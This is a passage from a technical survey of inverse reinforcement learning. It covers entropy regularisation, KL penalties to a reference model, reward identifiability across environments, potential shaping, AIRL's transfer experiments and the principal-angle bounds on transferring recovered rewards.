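If each update maximises this lower bound and the policy is exactly optimal each time, the likelihood never falls. This method is called trust-region reward optimisation, named after a similar method for policies.

The guarantee that the likelihood never falls is weak, because the update that maximises the bound leaves the reward unchanged. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount of 0.99, the formula makes C about 2.7 billion. Changing the rewards by up to 0.01 can then improve the approximation by at most 2, but adds a penalty of 27 million. The penalty exceeds the improvement for any discount and any number of actions.

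Chen and colleagues acknowledge that C is often too large. Their practical algorithm, PIRO, replaces it with a coefficient that adapts during training, and the evidence for PIRO is therefore experimental. They gave each method a single demonstration of a simulated walking or running robot and averaged the resulting scores over five runs:

| Robot | Demonstrator | Cloning | GAIL | IQ-Learn | ML-IRL | PIRO |
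|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,926 | 1,632 | 997 | 3,590 | 5,383 | 5,967 |
| Humanoid | 5,501 | 418 | 508 | 1,848 | 5,573 | 5,955 |
| Walker | 5,525 | 384 | 4,158 | 3,023 | 4,795 | 5,644 |
| Hopper | 3,633 | 1,034 | 3,536 | 3,425 | 3,316 | 3,362 |
| Half-cheetah | 12,266 | 221 | 1,299 | 3,826 | 11,873 | 12,587 |

ML-IRL had already made most of the improvement over GAIL, and PIRO adds another 1% to 18%. PIRO's lead over its rivals is wider on harder tasks. In the largest of three mazes, it scored 8.8, against 11.5 for the demonstrator and 3.4 for the best rival. But with ten demonstrations of a robot hand manipulating a pen, it scored only 254, against the demonstrator's 1,063. PIRO also takes 96 to 178 seconds per iteration, compared with 3 to 14 for GAIL. Chen and colleagues changed only the rivals' batch sizes and training steps, so some of the very low scores may come from settings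 suited to a different training budget. Their sensitivity tests vary the size of the reward updates but not the entropy bonus, so the table doesn't show how much of any score is due to entropy.

### From an entropy bonus to a reference model

A language model's state is the text so far, and its action is the next token, a word or part of a word. A plain entropy bonus suits this setting badly. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, choosing uniformly at random earns log 100,000 = 11.5 nats per token, for gibberish. Developers who train a language model by reinforcement learning therefore usually penalise it for departing from a reference model, often a copy from before this training began. The usual penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, and for each choice of token

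−β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β H(π) + β Σ π(a | s) log π_ref(a | s)

The first term on the right is the familiar entropy bonus. The second acts as an additional reward for tokens that the reference model considers likely. As Zhou and colleagues note, a uniform reference makes the second term constant, and the penalty reduces to maximum entropy. In general, the best policy is

π(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β)

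Suppose the reference model gives three possible replies probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and the reward is 0 for the first and 1 for each of the others. With β = 1, an entropy bonus changes the probabilities to 16%, 42% and 42%. The penalty changes them to 77%, 21% and 2%, so the third reply remains rare.

The first reply is the most common, although its reward is the lowest. An analyst who inferred rewards from the replies' probabilities, assuming a plain entropy bonus, would conclude that the first reply's reward was 1.3 higher than the second's, when it is 1 lower. To infer the rewards correctly, the analyst would have to compare each reply's probability with its probability under the reference model, and would therefore need to know the latter.

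### When inferring a reward amounts to fitting probabilities

On a deterministic map, an analyst can find the reward weights by maximising entropy or by maximising likelihood, with the same result. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how far this extends. They study the min-max form of IRL, which underlies both maximum causal entropy and GAIL. For each candidate reward r, its loss is

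(the highest return plus β × causal entropy that any policy achieves under r) − (the demonstrator's return under r)

and the method keeps the reward with the smallest loss. For the airport routes with β = 1, the loss is log Z − 0.5w, which is the average negative log-likelihood of a trip.

With random dynamics, the two losses differ for any single trajectory. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that β times the negative log-likelihood of the actions equals the min-max loss plus a term for luck. This term adds up, over the trajectory, the value of each state reached minus the average value of the states that could have been reached at that step. Luck averages out to zero over unlimited data, so the two methods are then equivalent. With deterministic dynamics, the luck term is always zero, so the methods agree on any data set.

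Someone with an unknown weight w on money faces the earlier choice between a sure 0 and an even chance of +2 or −2, gambles once and wins. Under the causal model, the negative log-likelihood is log 2 whatever w is. The min-max loss is log 2 − 2w, because the demonstrator's return includes the winnings. The difference, 2w, is the luck term. Since the min-max loss keeps falling as w rises, minimising it wrongly treats a lucky win as evidence that the person values money highly. After thousands of bets, wins and losses nearly cancel and this error fades.

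Likelihood, however, is harder to maximise. The min-max loss is convex, so a downhill search can't get trapped in a minimum that isn't the lowest. On a straight line between two candidate rewards, the loss never rises above the higher of its values at the two ends. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a small example in which the likelihood loss lacks this property. The example can be told as a journey. A driver starts on the west bank of a river, where a bridge always leads to the east bank and a ferry lands on either bank with equal chance. The driver can then stop at a café on the bank where they end up, or go on for a reward of 0. The recorded driver took the ferry, landed in the east and stopped at the café.

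| Reward of west café | Reward of east café | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.29 |
| −1 | 3 | 1.64 |
| −4 | 2 | 1.48 |

The middle row is halfway between the other two, yet it fits worse than both. A high value for the east café explains the stop but makes the ferry a strange choice, since the bridge was certain to get there. Making the west café attractive too or lowering the east café's value would improve the fit, but the fit is worse in between these two solutions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour say it is unclear whether anyone can maximise the likelihood efficiently under random dynamics, or whether any method can be both tractable and statistically optimal there.

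### What curvature contributes

Without the entropy bonus in the min-max loss for the airport routes, the best policy always takes the free route if w is negative and always takes the two-toll route if w is positive. The loss is then 0.5|w| to the left of zero and 1.5w to the right, which forms a V with its minimum at w = 0. The fitted reward is therefore zero everywhere, the degenerate answer that Ng and Russell warned about. With the entropy bonus, the loss is bowl-shaped and its minimum is at w = −0.83.

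Sampling errors also do less harm when the loss is bowl-shaped, because near the bottom it grows with the square of the distance from the minimum. With 100 recorded trips, the average number of tolls is typically off by about 0.07, which moves the fitted weight by about 0.14 but makes the forecasts worse by only about 0.005 nats per trip. With 10,000 trips, the error in the weight is ten times smaller, at about 0.014, and the added loss is a hundred times smaller, at about 0.00005 nats. If the loss were V-shaped, the added loss would be only ten times smaller, because it would be proportional to the distance.

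Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a version of this for rewards that are weighted sums of features, in finite-length tasks that may have continuous states and actions. With n demonstrations, the excess Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrator's trajectories and the model's falls as 1/n, and so does the squared error in the weights. Earlier results for IRL gave 1/√n for the excess loss. No method can make the squared weight error fall faster than 1/n when the dynamics are deterministic and the demonstrator fits the model.

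The theorem holds even if the demonstrator doesn't fit the model, but "excess" then means the error beyond that of the best available reward. It requires the loss to have curvature in every direction, so that no change in the weights leaves behaviour the same. It also requires a minimum number of demonstrations, which rises as the temperature or the curvature falls. In the gambling example, the loss is a straight line in w, so it has no curvature and the smallest amount of luck can push the estimate to an extreme.

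The theorem also weights the errors by curvature, which matters for inferring intent. Suppose drivers dislike tolls so much that w is −5. They pay a toll on about one trip in 150, so a sample of 100 trips contains no toll about half the time, and the fitted weight then goes to whatever limit the analyst has set. The forecasts remain excellent because drivers rarely take toll roads, but the estimate of how much they dislike tolls may be worthless.

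The faster rate doesn't apply to the return either. If the true reward lies within the chosen class, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bound the gap between the demonstrator's return and the learner's by a sampling error that shrinks as 1/√n, plus β times the largest possible difference in entropy between policies. Setting β to zero removes the second term, so if the goal is only a policy that does as well as the demonstrator, entropy is a source of bias in this bound. Entropy helps instead with estimating the reward and the probabilities.

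### A fast rate for adversarial imitation

Adversarial imitation needs both demonstrations and practice in the environment. In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues published an algorithm whose error falls as 1/K + 1/N, where K is the number of practice episodes and N the number of demonstrations. To reach an error of ε, the learner needs a number of each proportional to 1/ε, compared with 1/ε² for the earlier general methods in their comparison. For ε = 0.01, these factors are 100 and 10,000, before constants. The constants aren't small, and for practice episodes they include the fifth power of the task's length.

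Penalties on the policy and the reward make the objective curved for both players in the adversarial game. The policy is penalised for its Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference policy, and the reward for its squared size, averaged over the states and actions of both the demonstrator and the learner. In each episode, the algorithm plans backwards with a bonus for unfamiliar actions, runs the resulting policy once, and updates the reward. Because of the policy penalty's curvature, only the square of any error in the estimated values affects the objective. The reward penalty's curvature offsets the noise from reusing the same demonstrations.

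The proof assumes a convex class of rewards with values between −1 and 1. It also assumes Bellman completeness: for any reward in the class, the functions available for estimating values can exactly represent the outcome of one more step of planning. Neither the class of rewards nor the class of value functions may be too complex. Most importantly, both penalties keep fixed, positive weights, and the 1/K + 1/N rate applies to the objective that includes them. Zhou and colleagues say that it doesn't directly give the same rate for the ordinary difference in return. For that difference, earlier work had already proved that 1/ε² demonstrations are necessary in the worst case when demonstrators act randomly and the classes of policies are general.

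### Where generalisation has to come from

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a second equivalence, and it bears directly on the hope that inferred rewards work in new places. Take any policy p and define the reward

r(s, a) = β log p(a | s)

At the last decision, the value of every state is β log Σ p(a | s) = β log 1 = 0. The decision before it therefore has no future value to add, so the value there is also zero, and by induction it is zero at every earlier decision. The soft-optimal policy for this reward is then p itself. Min-max IRL over all rewards of this form is therefore the same problem as behavioural cloning over the corresponding policies, on any data set and even under random dynamics.

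If a driver turns left at a junction on 80% of trips, then with β = 1 the reward is log 0.8 = −0.22 for turning left and log 0.2 = −1.61 for turning right. These rewards reproduce the driver's behaviour exactly. If roadworks turn the left-hand street into a dead end, the reward for turning left is still higher, because neither reward depends on where the street leads.

An unrestricted class of rewards includes all of these. With unlimited data or deterministic dynamics, fitting such a class gives the same behaviour as fitting an unrestricted policy, and the entropy bonus doesn't help distinguish a reward for copying from a reward for reaching the goal. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) turn this connection into a procedure in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*. They clone the policy first, then work out which rewards would produce it and choose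 one by least squares. Since the cloned policy is fixed by then, the choice of reward can't improve its predictions on the original task.

Any generalisation beyond the data must therefore come from restrictions on the reward and from knowledge of the dynamics. In the airport example, every booth is restricted to the same weight. If the city opens a fourth route with three booths, its score is 0.434³ = 0.082, and the model predicts that it will get about 5% of the trips. With a separate, unrestricted reward for each route, the model could match the recorded trips at least as well, but it could not predict the new route's share. Entropy turns the scores into probabilities in both cases, but the 5% comes from assuming equal booth weights, and its accuracy depends on whether that assumption holds.

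Restricting the policy can limit error as well as restricting the reward does. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour compare a reward with d features to a cloned policy whose log-probabilities depend on d features. With deterministic dynamics, the error is of order d/n for both, provided that each model fits the demonstrator. IRL has the advantage when a simple reward leads to complicated behaviour, as when a dislike of tolls produces a different detour in every city, but cloning is better when the behaviour is simple and no reward in the chosen class explains it.

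Knowing the dynamics can also help in the original environment. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour cite a 2025 result by Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie that, with continuous actions, the errors of a broad class of cloning methods can grow exponentially with task length in the worst case. Min-max IRL avoids that growth if the chosen reward class contains the true reward and there are enough demonstrations to estimate returns for every reward in the class. Their bound for min-max IRL holds with β set to zero, so the protection comes from planning with the dynamics and doesn't depend on entropy.

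## Does assuming an entropy-maximising demonstrator identify the reward?

A driver who always takes the best route reveals very little about how much better that route is than the others. An observer sees the driver take the motorway every morning whether it saves one minute or an hour.

A soft-optimal driver sometimes takes the worse route, but less often the worse it is. In a choice with no later consequences, the probability of each action is proportional to exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the temperature. If a driver takes one road on 80% of trips and another on 20%, the rewards of the two roads must differ by β × ln(80/20), which is 1.39 at a temperature of 1 and 2.77 at a temperature of 2. The entropy assumption therefore adds information about the reward, but many rewards still fit the behaviour when actions have later consequences.

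### The missing value function

For a soft-optimal policy, β log π(a | s) equals Q(s, a) − V(s). Replacing Q with the immediate reward plus the discounted future value, and rearranging, gives

r(s, a) = β log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ E[ V(s′) | s, a ]

With unlimited data, an analyst can learn the policy and the dynamics. If the analyst also knows the temperature and the discount, V is the only unknown left in the formula. Cao and colleagues proved that the observed behaviour does not constrain V. Whatever number V assigns to each state, the observed policy is soft-optimal for the rewards the formula gives.

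To see why, put these rewards into the soft Bellman equation for the value of a state:

β log Σ exp((r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)])/β) = β log Σ π(a | s) exp(V(s)/β) = V(s)

The last step works because the probabilities add up to 1. The arbitrary numbers therefore solve the equation. When γ is below 1, the equation has only one solution, so these numbers are the true values under the new reward.

Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. A city with 100 junctions and three turns at each has 300 unknown rewards. The three probabilities at a junction add up to 1, so the policy provides only two independent numbers per junction, or 200 in all. The remaining 100 unknowns are the values of V, one for each junction.

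For a small case, suppose a driver leaves home either by the motorway, which ends the trip, or by the coast road, which leads to a village. In the village, the driver stops for lunch or drives on, and either choice ends the trip. The driver takes the coast road on 80% of trips and stops on half of the visits to the village. With β = 1 and γ = 0.9, all three of these rewards produce exactly that behaviour:

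| Reward | Coast road | Motorway | Stop for lunch | Drive on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes the road | 0.76 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Likes the village | 0 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| V set to zero | −0.22 | −1.61 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

For example, if the driver likes the village, being there is worth 0.85 + ln 2 = 1.54. Discounting reduces this to 1.39 at home, which is the gap that an 80–20 split requires. The other two rows give the same gap.

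The driver's choices show how much the driver wants an action together with everything it leads to, but not how much of that total comes now and how much comes later. An observer would need to know this split to tell a driver who wanted to be in the village from one who only passed through it.

### Potential shaping

Designers of reinforcement-learning systems knew a version of this freedom long before. They often add extra rewards to guide a learner towards its goal, and want to be sure that the additions don't change what the best behaviour is. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a safe way to do it. Choose a number Φ(s), called a potential, for each state, and for every move from s to s′ add

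γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole trip, each potential is added once and subtracted once, so everything cancels except the potential of the starting point, provided that places where trips end have a potential of zero. Every trip from home gains or loses the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that any other change, except multiplying all rewards by a positive number, can make the learner's policy suboptimal unless the designer knows more about the environment.

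A potential of −0.85 on the village turns the first row of the table into the second. The reward for the coast road falls by 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.76, and the rewards for both actions in the village rise by 0.85. In the formula for r, shaping replaces V with V − Φ, so in a single environment, choosing a different V is equivalent to applying potential shaping.

The two additions have different effects once the environment changes. Ng and colleagues' addition depends on the state that the agent actually reaches, so it leaves the optimal policy unchanged under any dynamics. If the reward can depend only on the state and action, as in the formula, the addition has to use the average of Φ(s′) under the current dynamics, and that average is wrong under other dynamics. For such rewards, *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that the analyst has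 to know the reward up to a constant, not just up to potential shaping, to use it in new environments.

### What a second environment adds

Suppose the council builds a bypass, so that the coast road no longer goes through the village and instead leads straight to the end of the trip. A driver who likes the road would then take it on 68% of trips, and one who likes the village would take it on 50%. Under the reward with V set to zero, the share would stay at 80%. The first few hundred trips after the bypass opens would be enough to tell these three explanations apart, provided the driver's tastes and temperature have not changed.

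Observing a second driver with the same tastes but less patience would work equally well. With a discount factor of 0.5 on the original roads, the shares for the three rewards are 75%, 68% and 80%.

Cao and colleagues prove a general version. Two demonstrators share a reward but face different dynamics or discounts. Writing out the formula for r for each of them and setting the two equal gives, for every state and action,

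V₁(s) − γ₁ E₁[V₁(s′)] − V₂(s) + γ₂ E₂[V₂(s′)] = β log π₂(a | s) − β log π₁(a | s)

The analyst knows the right-hand side, and the left-hand side is linear in the unknown values, of which there are 2n for n states. In a task that never ends, adding the same constant to every reward leaves behaviour unchanged, so at least one degree of freedom always remains. If there are no others, the reward is identifiable up to that constant.

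*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) expresses Cao and colleagues' identification condition in terms of reward shaping. Identification fails if shaping the reward with one potential in the first environment and a different potential in the second can produce the same new reward.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the condition into one that a computer can check. For each action a, let T₁(a) and T₂(a) be the tables of transition probabilities in the two environments, and let I be the identity matrix. Stack the blocks

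[ I − γ₁T₁(a) , I − γ₂T₂(a) ]

for all the actions on top of one another. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the resulting matrix has rank 2n − 1. In words, the equations must contain 2n − 1 independent facts about the 2n unknown values, which is everything except the constant. Demonstrations don't enter the matrix, so an analyst who knows the dynamics and discounts can check it before recording a single trip.

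In a simulation with 10 states and 5 actions, Cao and colleagues gave a fitting program the exact policy of an agent with a discount of 0.95. From six random starting points, the program matched the policy almost perfectly but didn't recover the true reward. When they added the same agent's policy under a discount of 0.25, the program consistently found the reward up to a constant, with errors about ten times smaller. Rolland and colleagues found that the rank was 35, as required, in all 100 random examples they checked with 18 states. The rank also reached the required value on a 100-square grid where moves went astray at two different rates.

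These tests used exact policies, but in practice policies must be estimated from finite data. If the two discounts are 0.90 and 0.89, the condition may hold, but in the coast-road example, drivers who like the road and drivers who like the village would differ by only about 0.14 percentage points in how often they take the road. Telling them apart would require hundreds of thousands of trips. Cao and colleagues note that the linear equations must be well conditioned, meaning that small errors in the estimated policies don't become large errors in the values. Rolland and colleagues add a safety margin for cases where the analyst has only estimated the dynamics.

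Some rewards cannot be identified however many environments the analyst observes. A driver may love sunshine and hate rain, but driving cannot change the weather, so this preference never affects a choice. Rolland and colleagues prove that the full reward is never identifiable if part of the state evolves independently of both the agent's actions and the rest of the state. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) gives a more extreme example, in which the next state is uniformly random whatever the agent does and one state has a reward 10 higher than all the others. The soft-optimal policy is to act at random, as it would be if all states had the same reward.

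### Identification by restricting the reward

An analyst with only one environment can rule out some rewards in advance. Rolland and colleagues tried this on a 400-state model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies randomly. With demonstrations from two environments, the matrix had a rank of 552, far below the required 799, as the theorem about uncontrollable variables predicts. They then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features (output, remaining capital and investment). The matrix for this restricted problem had 803 columns and a rank of 803, so even the constant was identifiable, and the program recovered the three weights.

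Another common restriction is that the reward depends only on the state. The immediate reward then cancels when the analyst compares two actions a and b in the same state:

β log( π(a | s) / π(b | s) ) = γ ( E[V(s′) | s, a] − E[V(s′) | s, b] )

If each action always has the same outcome, the driver's choices at a junction show how the values of the places they could go next compare. Two places are linked if the driver can reach either in one move from the same junction. Cao and colleagues prove that the state-only reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when chains of these links connect all the places. The 2018 paper that introduced AIRL had a similar theorem, but Cao and colleagues point out that it didn't state the role of the actions precisely, and that its condition is insufficient on some readings.

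On the coast road, this restriction excludes the driver who likes the road, because that reward gives two actions at home different values. The analyst therefore concludes that the driver likes the village. If the driver actually likes the road, the analyst is wrong and can't discover the error from any number of trips made before the bypass opens. In other cases, the analyst can sometimes detect a bad restriction from the data. If the driver had stopped for lunch on 70% of visits, for example, no state-only reward would fit, because both actions in the village lead to the same future.

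Kim and colleagues instead restrict the reward to be the same at every time step, in a task with a known deadline and deterministic dynamics. In their weaker sense of identifying the reward, the analyst learns how much the demonstrator prefers one whole trajectory to another. This is always possible in their setting if there is a single starting state, because the log-ratio of two trajectories' probabilities is the difference in their total rewards. In the stronger sense, the analyst learns the reward of each state and action up to a constant, which requires trajectories varied enough to work out individual rewards from the differences in totals.

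A deadline helps for a similar reason to a second discount. On the last move, the demonstrator's choice depends only on immediate rewards and the value of the final state. Comparing that choice with earlier ones shows how much the future mattered. Cao and colleagues extend the result to random dynamics and known final rewards. In the deterministic case, the result holds if the agent can stay put at the start, can reach every state within d moves, and has a deadline at least d + 1 moves away. But the analyst has to watch many runs, know how long the demonstrator expected each to last, and observe how the policy changes as the deadline approaches.

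### Which uses can tolerate the ambiguity

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) ask when ambiguity in the reward matters. They list the changes to a reward that would leave the data the same, and those that would not affect the result when the analyst uses the reward. The ambiguity is harmless if every change that preserves the data also preserves that result.

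For rewards that depend on the state, the action and the next state, they find that the soft-optimal policy determines the reward up to two kinds of change. One is potential shaping. The other, which they call S′-redistribution, moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average reward. For example, if a ferry is equally likely to land on either bank, a passenger would behave the same whether landing gives a reward of 0 on both banks or +10 on the east bank and −10 on the west.

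Neither change affects which policy is best in the environment where the demonstrations took place. An analyst who only wants the best route on the same map can therefore use any reward that fits. The coast road is best under the table's first two rewards, and also under the third. For this purpose, even demonstrations from an optimal driver are enough if they show all the best actions in every state.

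An analyst who wants to explain the driver's choices needs to know which of the three rewards is right, because they give incompatible explanations. So does an analyst who wants to use the reward in another environment. If the ferry starts landing on the east bank nine times in ten, its average reward is still 0 under one explanation but 8 under another. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an action's outcome probabilities change, then for any average you choose, some reward that fits the original data gives the action that average in the new environment. Restrictions on the reward can avoid this extreme result, but experiments on transfer have to test how well they work in practice.

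### Mistakes as measurements

We can tell how much the driver prefers one action only from how often the driver chooses something else. Skalse and colleagues find the same pattern when people compare short clips of behaviour and say which is better. If the chance of an error depends on the reward gap in a known way, noisy comparisons can reveal the reward itself for every possible move, whereas comparisons with no errors reveal only a preference order. Skalse and colleagues warn that this result relies heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data.

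Rolland and colleagues show that their results still hold if any strongly convex penalty on the policy, such as the sum of squared probabilities, replaces the entropy bonus. The inferred rewards do change, however. With half the sum of squares as the penalty, choosing between two actions 80% and 20% of the time implies a reward gap of 0.6, whereas entropy implies 1.39. At 95% and 5%, the gaps are 0.9 and 2.94. Changing the temperature cannot reconcile the two models, because it scales both gaps in a model equally, and the larger gap is 1.5 times the smaller under the squared penalty but 2.1 times under entropy. Data from two environments would identify a reward under either assumption, but the two rewards would be different.

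The temperature raises a similar problem. Cao and colleagues' theorems assume it is known. If it is unknown but constant, the analyst can recover the reward only up to scale. If it changes between environments, even the ratios between the inferred rewards can be wrong. Suppose the coast-road driver likes the road, and the temperature rises from 1 to 2 when the bypass opens, perhaps because the new junction is confusing. The driver then takes the coast road on 59% of trips. An analyst who assumes the temperature is still 1 infers a reward of 0.38 for the road and 0.42 for the village, and so attributes about half of the driver's preference to the village, which the driver doesn't care about.

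Preferences can also be measured without relying on mistakes. Cao and colleagues cite work by Amin, Singh and others, who showed that observing a perfectly optimal demonstrator in several suitably chosen environments can identify a state-only reward up to scale and a constant. For example, if an analyst gradually lengthens the coast road, the point at which the driver switches to the motorway shows how many minutes the coast is worth to the driver. This method needs far more control over the environment than most analysts have, but it doesn't require a theory of why people err.

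Most IRL programs return a single reward even when none of these conditions hold. Rolland and colleagues list feature matching, maximum margin and maximum causal entropy among the methods that select one reward from the many that fit, and say that none of them guarantees finding the true one. Setting V to zero also selects one reward, r = β log π, which Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use to show that IRL can amount to copying. On the coast road, the driver stopped for lunch half the time, so stopping gets a reward of −0.69, the logarithm of one half, whether or not the driver enjoys lunch.

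## Does a recovered reward still work when the environment changes?

Suppose roadworks swap the two exits from the coast-road driver's street, so that turning left now leads to the motorway and turning right leads to the coast. A cloned policy still turns left, now towards the motorway, on 80% of trips, because that is the behaviour it copied. An analyst who has inferred that the driver likes the village can use the same reward to plan again on the new map. The new plan turns right on 80% of trips, towards the village. Being able to replan like this is the main argument for inferring a reward instead of copying behaviour.

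The argument depends on which reward the analyst inferred. With the copying reward, r = β log π, planning on the new map gives 80% left turns, the same as the clone.

### AIRL: separating a reward from its shaping

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to extract the reward that survives such a change. Their method, AIRL, trains a policy against a discriminator, as GAIL does, but gives the discriminator a fixed form:

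D(s, a, s′) = exp(f(s, a, s′)) / ( exp(f(s, a, s′)) + π(a | s) )

D is the estimated probability that a move came from the demonstrator rather than the learner. Training only has to fit f, because the learner's policy π is already known. It alternates between improving D as a classifier and training the policy on the reward log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π. Summed over a trajectory, this reward is the return under f plus an entropy bonus. Once the learner imitates the demonstrator perfectly, D is 50% everywhere, so an unrestricted f ends up equal to log π, which rewards copying the demonstrator.

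To avoid this, Fu and colleagues split f into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γ h(s′) − h(s)

Here g is a reward that depends only on the state, and h has the form of a shaping potential. After training, the analyst keeps g and discards h. Fu and colleagues show that if the dynamics are deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, g is the true reward and h is the soft value function, each up to a constant.

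For the driver who likes the village, f for taking the coast road is log 0.8 = −0.22. This is the reward for being at home (0), plus the discounted value of the village (1.39), minus the value of home (1.61). For either action in the village, f is −0.69, which splits in the same way into 0.85 + 0 − 1.54. Removing the value terms, h, leaves a reward of 0.85 for the village and 0 for home, and planning with those rewards still leads to the village after the exits change places.

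Fu and colleagues call a reward disentangled if it leads to the same soft-optimal policy as the true reward under all the dynamics being considered. They state two theorems for the case where the true reward depends only on the state. First, a state-only reward that explains the behaviour in one environment is disentangled for all dynamics, provided that chains of one-step links connect all the states in that environment. Second, and conversely, a reward that is disentangled for all dynamics must be state-only.

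### A changed maze and a disabled ant

A small test in random environments with 16 states and 4 actions supported the theory. The state-only version of AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant, while the version whose reward could also depend on the action recovered a shaped reward. Under new transition probabilities, the state-only reward led to optimal behaviour, but the shaped reward led to behaviour only slightly better than random.

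Fu and colleagues then tried two simulated control tasks. In one, a point in a maze had to go left around a wall to reach a goal, and at test time it had to go right instead. In the other, a four-legged robot called an ant learned to run forwards. For the test, they shrank and disabled its two front legs. The demonstrators were agents trained on the true reward, which the IRL programs never saw. The table gives mean scores from *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, averaged over five runs. Higher scores are better.

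| Method | Changed maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL, reward on states and actions | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL, reward on states only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL, reward on states and actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL, reward on states only | −8.8 | 130.3 |
| GAIL's policy, reused unchanged | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Training on the true reward | −8.5 | 315.5 |

In the maze, the reward recovered by state-only AIRL worked nearly as well as the true reward. On the ant robot, it was the only inferred reward that produced any forward movement. The robot had run sideways in training, but now it turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs. It scored only 41% of what training on the true reward achieved.

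When its reward depended on both states and actions, AIRL did slightly worse in the maze than GAIL's policy reused unchanged. Both methods used an entropy bonus, and re-optimising a policy on the state-action reward didn't help, so the improvement came from restricting the reward to states. GAN-GCL, an adversarial version of guided cost learning that scores whole trajectories, is a weak comparison because it performed poorly even on the original tasks.

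Restricting the reward to depend only on the state can also lower performance when the environment stays the same. In a separate test of plain imitation on the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, AIRL scored 1,840 with an unrestricted reward and 892 with a state-only one, against 1,811 for the demonstrator. An analyst has to judge in advance whether the demonstrator's reward depends only on the state. Both transfer tasks involved reaching a place or moving forwards, which suits a state-only reward.

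### An almost correct reward can fail badly

The identification theorems described so far assume that the analyst knows the demonstrator's policy exactly. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) study what happens when the analyst has only a finite number of demonstrations and so recovers a reward that is only approximately right. They give a small example in which such a reward performs very badly in a new environment.

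An agent moves between a good place and a bad one, and gets a reward of 1 for every step it spends in the good place. In environment A, it lands in the bad place 75% of the time, whatever it does. In environment B, it lands there 25% of the time, except that one action in the bad place raises its probability of landing there again by a small amount β.

Actions have no effect in environment A, so a demonstrator who wants the good place behaves exactly like one who wants the bad place. In environment B, the only evidence is how often the demonstrator takes the one action that matters. With β = 0.01, a discount of 0.9 and a temperature of 1, a demonstrator who wants the good place takes that action 49.8% of the time, compared with 50.2% for one who wants the bad place. Telling them apart would take roughly 200,000 observed choices.

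Rolland and colleagues' rank condition holds for every β above zero, so unlimited data would be enough to identify the true reward. With less data, an analyst might infer the exact opposite of the true reward and find that both demonstrators look almost optimal under it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use this reversed reward in another environment, where actions matter. The resulting policy loses 4.81 units of discounted return, including the entropy bonus, in a setting where the most reward any policy could collect is 10.

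Environment A is also a counterexample to the AIRL theorem as Fu and colleagues stated it, though Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour didn't build it for that purpose. The agent can reach either place from either place, so all the states are linked. The true reward and its opposite both depend only on the state, and they produce identical behaviour in this environment. But they produce opposite behaviour elsewhere, so the reversed reward is not disentangled. The error in the proof is to conclude that every possible next state has the same potential, when we can infer from behaviour only that the actions lead to the same average potential. The conclusion follows when each action has one certain outcome, but not when outcomes are random. This is an example of the problem that Cao and colleagues found in the theorem's wording.

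Random outcomes weaken another part of AIRL's justification. Fu and colleagues aim to solve the maximum causal entropy problem, but in their appendix they start from the trajectory formula, which matches the causal model only when the dynamics are deterministic.

### Angles between environments

The failure in the two-place example happens because the environments are technically different but give the analyst almost the same information. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure this similarity with angles.

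In each environment, the reward changes that leave behaviour the same are those made by potential shaping, and they form a subspace. Any two of these subspaces share the direction that adds a constant to the reward. The rank condition checks only whether they share any others, while principal angles measure how close they come to sharing another. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other, and it is always zero because both contain the constant. The second is the smallest angle between directions orthogonal to the constant.

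A two-dimensional picture shows why the angle matters. Ignoring constants, each reward is a point on a sheet of paper. Demonstrations in one environment narrow the true reward down to a long strip, which gets narrower with more data, and demonstrations in another environment give a second strip. Strips that cross at right angles overlap in a small square, but nearly parallel strips overlap in a long, thin diamond. The rewards at the diamond's far ends fit both sets of demonstrations, yet are quite unlike the true one. If each strip extends a distance δ either side of its centre line and the strips cross at an angle θ, the far corners are δ / sin(θ/2) from the middle.

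Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour turn this picture into a guarantee for two environments. If both demonstrators are within ε̂ of optimal under the recovered reward, then in any environment with the same states and actions, the policy for that reward loses at most

ε = ε̂ / ( η σ sin²(θ₂/2) )

compared with the best policy for the true reward. θ₂ is the second principal angle. The constant η depends on the entropy penalty, and σ measures how strongly behaviour responds to a change in the reward. Reducing the angle from 90 to 9 degrees makes the bound 81 times larger.

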